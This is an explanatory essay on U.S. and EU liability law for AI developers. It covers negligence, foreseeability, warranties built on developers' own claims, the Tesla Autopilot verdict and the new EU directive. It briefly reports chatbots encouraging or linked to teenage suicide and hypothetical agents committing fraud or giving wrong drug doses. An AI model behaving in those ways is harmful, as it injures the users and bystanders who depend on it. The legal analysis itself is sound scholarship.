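# Holding AI developers liable on the basis of their own claims about intended use and capability

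## Why foreseeability is hard to prove for AI, and what developers' claims could add

Before an AI company releases a model, it publishes information about what the model is for, how it scored on tests, which dangers the company looked for and what customers may not do with it. Some of these statements declare an *intended use*, the purpose for which a maker offers a product. Others are *ex ante capability claims*, statements made before release about what a model can do, is likely to do or cannot do. Claim-based liability is the proposal that such statements should help determine what the developer ought to have foreseen, or must compensate for, after someone is harmed.

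The proposal belongs to tort law, which lets an injured person sue for compensation. Most of the debate concerns the United States, home to most of the leading developers. Ramakrishnan observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers there today. State courts have not yet settled whether a model also counts as a "product", which would make it subject to stricter rules. Negligence depends heavily on *foreseeability*, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated this kind of harm. This is hard to prove for AI because models learn their behaviour from training data, and developers often cannot explain why a model did what it did. A developer facing a lawsuit can therefore nearly always reply that nobody foresaw the harm.

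### How negligence works

A plaintiff, the person who sues, must prove that the defendant owed them a *duty* of care and *breached* it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. The plaintiff must also prove that the breach *caused* the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it (factual cause) and that the link is close enough to make liability fair (proximate cause). Finally, the plaintiff must have suffered *damage* of a kind the law compensates. Each of these four elements must be proved to the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, reduces them to "undue carelessness". A court would examine how people designed, tested and maintained an AI system, and a developer could not plead ignorance of a technique in common use.

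The damage requirement alone rules out negligence claims over many AI mishaps, because financial loss without bodily injury or property damage usually does not count. Ramakrishnan gives the hypothetical example of a small business whose customer-service model malfunctions and makes an offer. A customer who accepts the offer and loses money by relying on it currently has no negligence claim against the developer, however foreseeable the loss.

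Foreseeability can matter to duty, breach and proximate cause, and a different person may decide it each time. The judge decides duty. The classic case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), in which a railway guard caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring a bystander some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held for the majority that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to someone standing where she was. The dissenting judge would have left foreseeability to the jury as part of proximate cause.

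American states still disagree about the role of foreseeability in deciding whether a defendant owes a duty of care. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes their approaches, drawing on a survey of the case law by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty question entirely. Oregon in effect presumes a duty, while Iowa and Nebraska presume one unless there are strong policy reasons against it. New York courts examine the particular facts, which lets a judge end a case before a jury hears it.

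At the breach stage the jury considers how likely and how serious an injury looked beforehand, and what precautions were available. Lawyers often express the weighing in a formula that goes back to Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. The exact injury need not have been foreseeable. Abungu borrows an illustration from Cardi: two friends drink equally and drive home, one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, and both are equally negligent, since both exposed others to the same range of dangers. The jury must also put hindsight aside and judge by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. Here a statement with a date on it, from before the accident, has obvious value.

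Proximate cause is again mostly a question for the jury, which considers whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". According to Abungu, a claim can fail because the type of injury or the chain of events was unexpected, or because the victim was outside the zone of foreseeable danger. Choi reads the test more favourably to plaintiffs, arguing that the precise manner of injury hardly matters as long as the defendant should have foreseen its general nature. Choi thinks a developer has a better defence where a third party has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently.

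Choi and Abungu also disagree about where the main obstacle lies. Choi writes that duty goes unchallenged in most negligence cases, while Abungu considers it the stage most in need of reform. They may both be right, because a driver who hits a pedestrian will rarely contest duty, but the maker of a novel technology with distant victims has good reason to. Choi accepts that some courts might find no duty towards remote victims of a free AI service. Courts have only begun to decide AI injury cases, so there is little case law to settle the question.

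### One accident, described twice

In Abungu's main example, a hospital uses an autonomous agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little or no human oversight) to schedule treatment and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies.

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable can depend on how generally it is described, and legal doctrine does not precisely fix the level of generality. Suppose a patient dies after an AI agent schedules a hospital's surgeries badly. The developer's lawyer could say the death came from an interaction between the agent's planning algorithm and that particular hospital's data, which no reasonable developer could have anticipated. The family's lawyer could say that a system for ordering surgeries got the order wrong and a patient died for lack of surgery, which anybody could have anticipated. Both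 descriptions fit the same facts, so two courts could reach opposite conclusions about the same death.

Any accident can seem less foreseeable when described more narrowly. A brake failure can sound like a freak event if one describes the metallurgy closely enough. With AI, a narrow description is almost always available, because the path from input to output runs through billions of learned numbers that no one has read. Abungu reports the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee's argument that if the people who built the system could not foresee its behaviour, a "reasonable person" can hardly do better. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* draws on cognitive science to add that people predict the behaviour of others by analogy with themselves. They are drawn to do the same with a model that talks like a person, but the analogy fails. When Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending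 machine, for example, Claude stocked it with tungsten cubes. Developers can at least test for such oddities, but Rane's paradox is that the people best able to foresee AI harm have the least incentive to try.

The broad description, "Software makes mistakes, and mistakes can hurt people," covers every accident, so a test based on it would not limit liability. Courts lack a way to choose between descriptions that doesn't rely on reasons either side made up for the trial. A developer's own claim might supply one. Suppose the hospital agent's developer had announced that the agent ranks surgical patients by urgency and agrees with senior doctors 97 times in 100. Then "the agent ranks a patient wrongly" would be the developer's own description of how its product fails, written before anyone had a stake in the wording.

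### The proposed rule

Put as a rule, claim-based liability would run roughly as follows:

> If a developer stated before release what a model is for, what it can do or how it fails, the court treats the kinds of harm that the statement describes or plainly implies as foreseeable to the developer. The injured person must still prove breach, causation and damage. A statement that excludes a use reduces the developer's responsibility only to the extent that the developer's other statements and conduct are consistent with the exclusion.

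The rule is fairly modest. A developer who foresaw a harm and took every sensible precaution against it has not been negligent and would still win under the rule. The last sentence is the most open to dispute, as a hypothetical case shows.

A developer sells a general-purpose agent for customer service. It reports that the agent wrongly answered 2 per cent of test questions about orders, bills and deliveries in its *system card*, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, abilities, risks and limits. The usage policy includes the words "not for medical advice". A clinic buys the agent to handle appointments and later lets it answer patients' questions about their medication. The clinic is a *deployer*, a business that builds a developer's model into its own service or uses it in its own work. The agent tells a patient to take the wrong dose, and the patient takes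 it and ends up in hospital. The patient has never seen the system card or the usage policy.

**A claim as evidence.** The error rate shows that the developer knew some answers would be wrong, even if the patient never read it. It also gives the jury a starting figure for P. Suppose the agent answers 5,000 questions a year and gets about 100 wrong. If the wrong answers concern deliveries and cost $20 each, the expected loss is $2,000, and skipping a $10,000 safeguard would not seem careless. If they concern medication, and one in fifty leads to an injury costing $40,000, the expected loss is $80,000 and the same safeguard looks required.

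This arithmetic has two weaknesses. The developer measured the 2 per cent on questions about parcels, and it may not hold for drug doses. A single rate also does not show which errors occur. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, illustrates this with tools that read medical scans, where a false alarm leads to a follow-up appointment but a missed tumour may lead to a death, so no single measure of accuracy suits every application.

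The disclaimer "Not for medical advice" is also evidence against the developer, since a company does not usually exclude a use it has never thought of. On that reading, the clinic's conduct was a *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, one the developer did not intend but should have expected. But some exclusions are boilerplate copied from a competitor, and if courts treated every warning as an admission of foresight, developers would learn to stop giving warnings.

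If the developer has in effect promised an error rate of 2 per cent and the true rate is 6, a buyer may have a remedy without proving carelessness. In sales law, such a statement is an express warranty when it becomes part of the bargain. That may help the clinic, if it used the agent as sold. It is less clear whether it helps the patient, who was not part of the bargain.

Ramakrishnan argues that developers' promises to governments could create a duty to the public. Many developers have made voluntary commitments to governments to guard against models that behave in seriously harmful ways. Under the principle of *estoppel*, a person sometimes may not go back on a statement that others have relied on. Ramakrishnan concedes that an injured member of the public will rarely have relied on such a commitment. But governments obtained the commitments partly to protect people like the victim, and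 plausibly held back from regulating because they had them. Ramakrishnan concludes that developers should therefore not be able to deny that they have a duty to take care not to release agents that commit fraud and comparable wrongs. Ramakrishnan finds a precedent in product liability, which grew in part out of a seller's implied assurance to customers and became a duty to everyone. Extending the argument from governments to victims is still a large step, and it depends on a guess about what regulators would have done without the commitments. The resulting liability would be mild, however, because developers would be liable only for failing to take reasonable care.

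If a clinic uses an agent to answer questions about pills, the developer may respond that it told the clinic not to. Such a *limiting statement*, which excludes a use or disclaims an ability, has some force under Herbosch's account of the deployer's duties. A deployer must choose an agent suited to the job, and choosing a clearly unsuitable one will generally be negligent. The care it owes also increases with how much the developer has told it. But a limiting statement doesn't automatically clear the developer, which Herbosch says must both build a reliable system and equip deployers to use it safely. The exclusion would look like a weak defense if the developer could see from its logs that the clinic was sending thousands of questions about pills and kept billing for them.

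Rane would intervene earlier, by requiring a review whenever someone proposes to use a model for a purpose it was not tested for. Her example is a risk-scoring tool built to assist bail decisions and later marketed for sentencing. The seller encouraged that new use, whereas the clinic's use violated the seller's written terms, though the seller may have known about it.

Rane also shows that published claims could work in the opposite direction. She would have courts presume that AI behaviour is unpredictable and unsuitable wherever it could seriously hurt people, and let developers rebut the presumption by publishing thorough tests, preferably by independent parties with data that others can check. Disclosure would then lower a developer's exposure, where under the rule above it may raise it. (Her complaint that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reveal no such testing overlooks the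 system cards that all three companies publish, though these fall well short of what she asks for.)

### Kinds of claim, and where developers make them

How much a statement can prove depends first on its content. The examples below come from the clinic case, with a forecast and a safety claim added.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The agent is for customer service | Which users, tasks and injuries the developer had in view |
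| Measured capability | The agent answered 2 per cent of test questions wrongly | How often the developer expected failures, under conditions like those of the test |
| Forecast | The next version will handle most calls without staff | What the developer expected, with no measurement behind it yet |
| Safety claim | We test for harmful answers before every release | What care the developer has said it takes |
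| Limiting statement | Not for medical advice | Which uses the developer had thought of and declined to answer for |

Developers' claims vary a good deal in precision. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's description of Claude 4 as "the world's best coding model", which is close to a slogan, and its April 2026 statement that a newer model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. A developer that has made the second kind of claim would struggle to persuade a jury that it could not foresee somebody using the model to break into computers. Capability claims usually make the company look good, but they also describe abilities that people could misuse.

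Where a developer makes a claim also matters. System cards include dates, figures and some description of the method, which makes them the best evidence of what a developer knew. Usage policies are terms for customers and contain most of the limiting statements. Developers use safety frameworks to explain which dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do if they find them, and California now requires large developers to publish one. Advertisements describe products to buyers in broad terms, and investor filings contain forecasts and warnings about what might go wrong. A company may describe the same model differently in each of these. If advertisements for the customer-service agent had offered answers to "anything your customers ask", the clinic could cite them against the usage policy, and under the last sentence of the proposed rule, the contradiction would count against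 the developer.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether developers' safety claims are true. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) treats this opacity as an obstacle to assigning liability at all. It still argues that voluntary standards already have legal force, because American courts measure care by reasonable practice and not just common practice. It relies on a 1932 case about a tugboat that sailed without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. The case supports the narrower conclusion that following custom does not excuse a careless defendant. A jury would still have to decide whether a company that published a safety framework and then ignored it was negligent, and the framework would be one piece of evidence. Choi similarly treats compliance with official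 AI standards only as persuasive evidence of reasonable care.

### Other answers to the foreseeability problem

To deal with the problem, several scholars would either change legal doctrine or leave it mostly unchanged, without giving developers' claims a special role.

Herbosch would change the law least. Negligence requires only that the *category* of harm be foreseeable, and a developer knows that its system will sometimes err and roughly what will follow, such as a misread scan or a self-driving car collision. On this view, people are alarmed about unpredictable AI because they treat the technology as more exceptional than it is. The argument works well for the systems Herbosch has in mind, which perform specific tasks and fail in readily identifiable ways. Herbosch grants that this may change as agents become more autonomous and take on more kinds of work. That reservation now applies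 to the main commercial products. Ramakrishnan calls foundation models, the broadly trained models behind today's chatbots and agents, "polymathic" and "protean", and the list of tasks at which such a model might fail has no obvious end. A declared intended use, such as "customer service", would partly restore a boundary by giving the court a limited set of tasks and letting it say which harms go with them.

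Abungu would fix the categories in law. Under this proposal, courts in states where judges examine duty fact by fact should accept as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the *misuse, misalignment or malfunction* of a developer's autonomous agent (misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). The family in the hospital case would then get past the duty stage without showing that anyone could have predicted this scheduling error. The developer could still argue before a jury that it took reasonable care, or that the death was too remote. The proposal covers only highly autonomous agents and only personal injury.

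Abungu supports this with an argument about "abstraction choices" taken from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and colleagues. Engineers define a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore the rest. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but does not ask where the beans come from. AI developers do the same when they set a goal, let the training process determine how the model reaches it, and accept that they will not understand the result. They could have used decision trees or rule-based systems, which people can inspect, but they chose opaque models because those perform better. Abungu argues that because developers chose unpredictability, they should not be able to plead it as a defence.

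Abungu considers three replies. The first is that such complex systems are inherently opaque, and he answers that building them is itself an extreme form of abstraction. The second is that companies spend money on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, but he regards this as repair work, secondary to performance. The third is that the whole industry builds models this way, and he answers, as the tugboat court did, that custom is no excuse.

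The first reply is stronger than Abungu acknowledges. No decision tree can do what a general-purpose agent does, so the developer's choice was whether to build the agent at all. He nearly says this when he writes that abstraction choices "are the reason the technology functions as it does". That choice is a good reason to make developers bear the risk of their products, but it doesn't show that they foresaw anything, and it fits liability without fault better than negligence. If courts adopted his categories, developers' claims would matter little at the duty stage, but they would matter later, when the jury considers what the particular developer knew and how much care it took.

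Ramakrishnan is concerned with breach. A plaintiff may be able to show that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to commit suicide, yet find it costly to prove what the developer did wrong in training or testing it. The experts who could explain this are scarce, and many have worked for the leading companies or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a *malfunction doctrine* for negligence, under which proof that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way should be enough for the plaintiff to have a jury decide the question of breach. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken care. The existing doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") is similar, since it lets a jury infer carelessness from a kind of accident that usually results from carelessness.

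Much then depends on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. The wrong dose at the clinic does not meet the first standard, because the agent made a mistake. Under the second, the developer's claims matter again, but they affect users and third parties differently. A clinic that has read "2 per cent" and "not for medical advice" can hardly say it expected flawless medical answers, whereas the patient, who has read neither, expected the clinic's assistant to give the correct dose.

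Weil goes furthest in *Your AI Breaks It?*, proposing to hold developers liable without proof of carelessness. Someone who uses dynamite or keeps a tiger is liable for resulting injuries even after taking every reasonable precaution, because the law regards these activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil would extend this *strict liability* to the development of frontier AI, the most capable current models. In the *Post series on “Liability Law for reducing Existential Risk from AI”*, he criticizes current law because plaintiffs must prove negligence and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish and deter. Abungu reports that where Weil has to work within negligence, he asks judges to interpret foreseeability broadly when they assess proximate cause.

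*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view of Ramakrishnan and two co-authors that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability because much of the benefit of a powerful model goes to people who never pay the developer for it. A company that must pay for all the harm but captures only part of the benefit may hold back models that society would be better off having. The objection is strongest for widely useful abilities, such as finding security flaws so that others can fix them, and weakest for a model whose main distinction is that it could cause a catastrophe.

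Strict liability would make a developer's claims much less important as evidence of fault, but they would still be useful for pricing insurance. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman Klein Center's notice of a talk by Weil, outlines another part of his scheme, which would require developers to carry liability insurance in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. To price such a policy, an insurer would need to know those capabilities, and would have to start from the developer's own measurements or commission new ones.

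## How product liability law makes sellers answer for what they say

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries caused by their products. Several of its rules depend on what the seller said about the product, and some apply even if the seller took every care.

The classic example is *Baxter v. Ford Motor Co.* (1932). Baxter bought a new Ford from a dealer in Washington State in 1930. Ford's sales material described the windshield as "shatter-proof" glass that would not fly or shatter "under the hardest impact". A few months later a pebble from a passing car hit the windshield, and a piece of glass destroyed one of Baxter's eyes. His only contract was with the dealer, and he had no proof that Ford had been careless. The Washington Supreme Court still let him take his claim against Ford to a jury, because an ordinary buyer cannot test a windshield and has to trust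 the maker's description.

Ford later argued that nobody made a better windshield. In 1934 the same court held that this was no defence, because Ford had a duty to know its statement was true before making it. If Ford had advertised only a "strong" windshield, Baxter would probably have lost. An AI developer who pleads that nobody can fully predict a model's behaviour is making much the same argument, and that argument should also fail if the developer made a specific claim that proves false.

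### Express warranty

Sales law has its own version of the rule in section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute whose sales provisions every state except Louisiana has adopted. A buyer who sues on an express warranty must show that:

1. the seller stated a fact about the goods, made a promise about them, described them or showed a sample;
2. the statement became part of "the basis of the bargain";
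3. the goods did not match it; and
4. the mismatch caused the buyer's loss, which can include bodily injury.

The buyer must also tell the seller about the problem within a reasonable time. The seller can be liable without having used the word "warranty" or meant to give one, even if it honestly believed its claim and tested the product carefully.

Sellers are not liable for opinion or general praise, which lawyers call *puffery*. Courts identify puffery mainly by asking whether the statement is specific enough to check. "The world's best coding model" is probably puffery, while "Agrees with senior doctors 97 times in 100" is a statement of fact. The distinction rewards vagueness, because a developer who publishes a careful figure takes on more legal risk than one who publishes a slogan.

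States disagree about how much attention a buyer must have paid to a seller's statement. According to the Code's official commentary, a seller's factual statements are part of the bargain unless the seller proves otherwise, but some courts still expect the buyer to have known of the statement or relied on it. This matters for system cards, which few customers read before signing a contract. Tesla owners faced a similar difficulty in a false-advertising case about self-driving, where the company opposed a class action by arguing that nobody had proved every buyer saw the webpage in question, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers later asked the full appeals court to let them proceed as a class.

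A seller can easily disclaim *implied* warranties, the unspoken guarantees that goods are fit to use, normally with conspicuous wording or the phrase "as is." Express warranties are harder to disclaim. Under section 2-316, a court reads the promise and the disclaimer as consistent if it reasonably can, and if it cannot, the promise prevails. If a seller calls a watch waterproof, for example, a clause disclaiming all statements about water does not cancel that promise. However, if the parties sign a written contract and declare it complete, the court may refuse to consider the seller's earlier statements.

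Section 2-318 deals with injured people who bought nothing. It offers states three alternatives:

- **Alternative A**, the most widely adopted, extends the seller's warranty to the buyer's family, household and house guests if they suffer bodily injury.
- **Alternative B** extends it to any individual who could reasonably be expected to use the goods or be affected by them, again for bodily injury.
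- **Alternative C** covers companies as well as individuals, and other kinds of loss.

A pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes falls outside Alternative A. Under B or C the pedestrian can sue, but only on the warranty that the driver received. If the maker's claim about the brakes played no part in the driver's purchase, there is no warranty for the pedestrian to enforce. A bystander who never read the claim therefore usually cannot recover under warranty law and has to sue on other grounds.

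### Misrepresentation to the public

Section 402B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* partly fills this gap. A Restatement is a summary of the law that courts may choose to follow, written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Under section 402B, a business that sells goods is liable if it misrepresents an important fact about their character or quality to the public and a consumer suffers physical harm by justifiably relying on the misrepresentation. As in *Baxter*, the seller is liable even if it was honest and careful and the consumer bought nothing from it.

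The injured person need not be the one who relied on the statement. In the Institute's example, a husband buys a car because of what the maker says about its brakes and lets his wife drive it. Her claim can rest on his reliance, even though she never heard the statement. The Institute left open whether someone who was not using the product, such as a pedestrian, could sue.

### Warnings and design

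Two other kinds of legal claim require no false statement, though the seller's statements often become evidence in them. Both grew out of a long expansion of manufacturers' liability, which *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces through successive technologies. In the nineteenth century, an injured person generally needed a contract with the manufacturer. A New York court ended that rule for cars when it let the owner of a defective Buick sue its maker for negligence. Mass production then led courts to impose strict liability for defective products, which the Restatement endorsed in 1965. This liability is now less strict than its name suggests, because most courts have moved back towards weighing a design's risks against its benefits and judging whether warnings were reasonable (Sharkey, 2024).

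Florida, whose law governs the main case below, uses two tests for a defective design:

- **Consumer expectations.** The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended *or in a reasonably foreseeable way*.
- **Risk and utility.** A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without it the product is not reasonably safe.

A manufacturer can be liable for harm from any foreseeable use of its product, not only the uses it declares. A chair manufacturer, for example, has to expect that people will stand on chairs. Advertising can widen the range of foreseeable uses, and it also affects what consumers expect.

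For *failure to warn*, the plaintiff must show that a warning was inadequate and that its inadequacy caused the injury. Nobody has to warn of an obvious danger. A user who never read a warning usually cannot challenge its wording, unless the maker put it where users were unlikely to find it. The plaintiff need not be the product's user. In one Florida case, a woman whose employer had brought in painters sued the paint manufacturer for not telling the painters that their mixture could harm the breathing of people nearby. Failure to warn can therefore give a bystander a claim that warranty does not.

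### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A federal jury in Miami applied these rules to driving software in 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in Key Largo with Tesla's Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steers and keeps a distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph, above the 45 mph limit Autopilot applied on such roads. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake.

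Tesla's public claims about Autopilot differed sharply from its instructions to owners:

| Subject | Public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk | Owner's manual |
|---|---|---|
| Who is driving | A commercial: the person in the driver's seat is "only there for legal reasons" | Drivers must keep their hands on the wheel at all times |
| Paying attention | Musk in 2017: in about two years, owners could sleep while their cars drove | Drivers must watch the road and be ready to act immediately |
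| Avoiding crashes | Musk: cars with Autopilot were "safer than human drivers" | Cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, and depending on it to avoid a crash can kill |

The manual also restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla's software let drivers turn it on elsewhere, including on the two-lane road where McGee crashed.

McGee had not read the manual, and there was no evidence that he had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements. He had probably watched online videos, including one of people driving hands-free. He knew he was responsible for the car, but he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked vehicle.

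Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the victims' claim for negligent misrepresentation. Florida law requires the plaintiff to have relied on the false statement, and the two victims, who were standing beside a road, had not relied on anything Tesla said. Their lawyers argued that McGee's reliance should be enough, but Bloom disagreed.

Tesla's statements still mattered to whether it had a duty to warn. Tesla argued that it had none, because everybody knows that a driver must watch the road. Judge Bloom instead defined the relevant danger as relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. The product's name and Musk's public claims could have hidden that danger from an ordinary consumer, and Tesla's own surveys had found that many people thought Autopilot meant the car could drive itself. Because the test concerns a reasonable person, the victims could use these statements without showing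 that McGee had heard them or that anyone at the scene had relied on them.

Tesla's warnings did not end the case either. Dashboard messages told drivers to hold the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so Bloom treated them as instructions rather than warnings. The electronic manual on the car's touchscreen did mention death, but an expert for the victims testified that it was hard to reach. Bloom left the jury to decide whether that was why McGee had never read it.

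The design claim depended more on Tesla's conduct. After a fatal crash in 2016, federal investigators had recommended that Tesla restrict automated driving to the conditions it was designed for. In the three months McGee owned his car, it recorded 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut itself off because he was not paying attention. He could clear a strikeout by shifting into park and back into drive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

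In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent. The litigation tracker *Tesla on Trial* puts the victims' total compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) complained that the victims' lawyers had distracted the jury from the 2019 technology by "hammering" Musk's predictions about future cars. Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, where its supporters filed briefs in July 2026.

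The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes the broadest case for reversal. The victims had faulted the car for lacking three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, camera monitoring of the driver, and automatic braking for objects outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these were not standard in 2019, so no ordinary consumer expected them. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. It also fears that manufacturers will leave out safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for not adding more.

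This argument is persuasive about braking but weaker about unsuitable roads, because Tesla identified those roads in its manual and, according to the victims' evidence, had the technology to keep Autopilot off them. The manual's statement of Autopilot's limits therefore helped show that Tesla had foreseen the misuse.

Punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury mainly blamed the driver. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to reverse, or at least cap punitive damages at three times Tesla's compensatory share. Tesla puts that share at $42.3 million, which would make the cap about $127 million. In another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*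 (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over technology that Tesla "did not advertise and that did not exist". Bloom distinguished *Banner* because she had fuller evidence, including evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could fix it.

The verdict doesn't show how much Musk's statements influenced the jury. Shareholders have had little success suing over similar statements. Hawkins (2024) reports that a federal judge dismissed an investors' suit against Tesla partly because many of Musk's self-driving claims were "corporate puffery". The two outcomes are compatible because the investors had to prove fraud, whereas the crash victims only had to show what ordinary drivers might believe, and even a claim too vague to be a promise can persuade drivers to take their eyes off the road.

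### Is an AI system a product?

Tesla sold a car, so nobody doubted that product liability applied. Software by itself is a harder case. *From Code to Courtroom*, by Berbari and Laws, describes a long line of decisions in which American courts treated software and websites as services or information. The product liability statutes in Tennessee and Ohio still cover only tangible things.

Federal trial courts have begun to take a different view. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters, after he became attached to one of them and killed himself. The court held that the app could be a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, but not for claims about what the characters said. The decision let part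 of the case continue but did not decide whether the app was defective.

Other courts have made similar distinctions. In 2023, a California court examined social media apps feature by feature, asking which features resembled ordinary consumer goods. In *Doe v. Lyft* (2024), a federal court in Kansas allowed a product claim over a ride-hailing app whose identity checks had failed to stop a fraudulent driver. In November 2025, an Illinois federal court wrote in a case against the betting company DraftKings that the question "must be treated thoughtfully". Berbari and Laws conclude that courts are abandoning the idea that software can never be a product, but have not agreed on what should replace it. A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would settle the matter for AI systems by classifying them as products.

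Sharkey would have courts treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale. That may be a good reason for liability, but it is an awkward definition, since a small developer's model could then be a service until it became popular. The problem with the approach in *Garcia* is that language models do most of their harm through words, so plaintiffs will have to attribute each bad answer to a missing safeguard. They will often be able to, because developers decide which subjects a model should refuse. Plaintiffs will have more trouble calling a bad answer a *manufacturing* defect, meaning a departure from the maker's own design. The victims in *Benavides* suggested that mistakes in AI software might qualify, but Bloom dismissed that claim because nothing showed that McGee's car differed from what Tesla had intended.

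### The European directive

In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) defines software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. If a state is late, a victim there cannot ordinarily sue a private company on the directive alone, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

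Liability doesn't depend on fault or on a contract. Anyone who suffers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm or certain kinds of damage to property or data can claim, so a bystander is in the same position as a buyer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court considers, among other things:

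- how the maker presents the product, including its labels and instructions;
- its reasonably foreseeable use;
- the effect of any ability to go on learning after release; and
- the needs of the people it is meant for.

The maker's claims directly affect the standard of safety, and victims do not have to show that they read those claims. According to the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A warning alone cannot make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim.

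The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the victim has presented enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Courts must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use. This last presumption resembles the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

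The defence most relevant to AI covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may withhold it in some circumstances. Where it applies, the test is what science could have revealed, so a company's own ignorance is no excuse. The relevant period also continues for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and keeps updating it would therefore have to take account of discoveries made after release. Its system card could also defeat the defence, since a company that has measured a type of failure and published the result can hardly claim that nobody could have discovered it.

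### The clinic's options, and the patient's

In the earlier example, a clinic's customer-service agent gave a patient the wrong dose, although the developer's usage policy said "not for medical advice".

The clinic could sue for breach of express warranty. It would have to persuade a court that a hosted AI service counts as "goods", which is doubtful, and then identify what the developer promised. Read literally, the 2 per cent error rate in the system card reports the result of a past test, which is a true statement if the test was honest. The clinic would have a stronger claim if the sales contract promised that rate in service and the agent fell short of it, but even then the promise would be about parcels and bills.

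Suppose the developer had also advertised that the agent answers "anything your customers ask". A court might dismiss this as puffery. Otherwise, it would try to reconcile the advertisement with the usage policy, and could sensibly read the two together as "anything except medical questions". If the advertisement had instead shown the agent advising someone about medication, no court could reconcile it with the exclusion. The advertisement would then prevail, unless the written contract kept it out of evidence.

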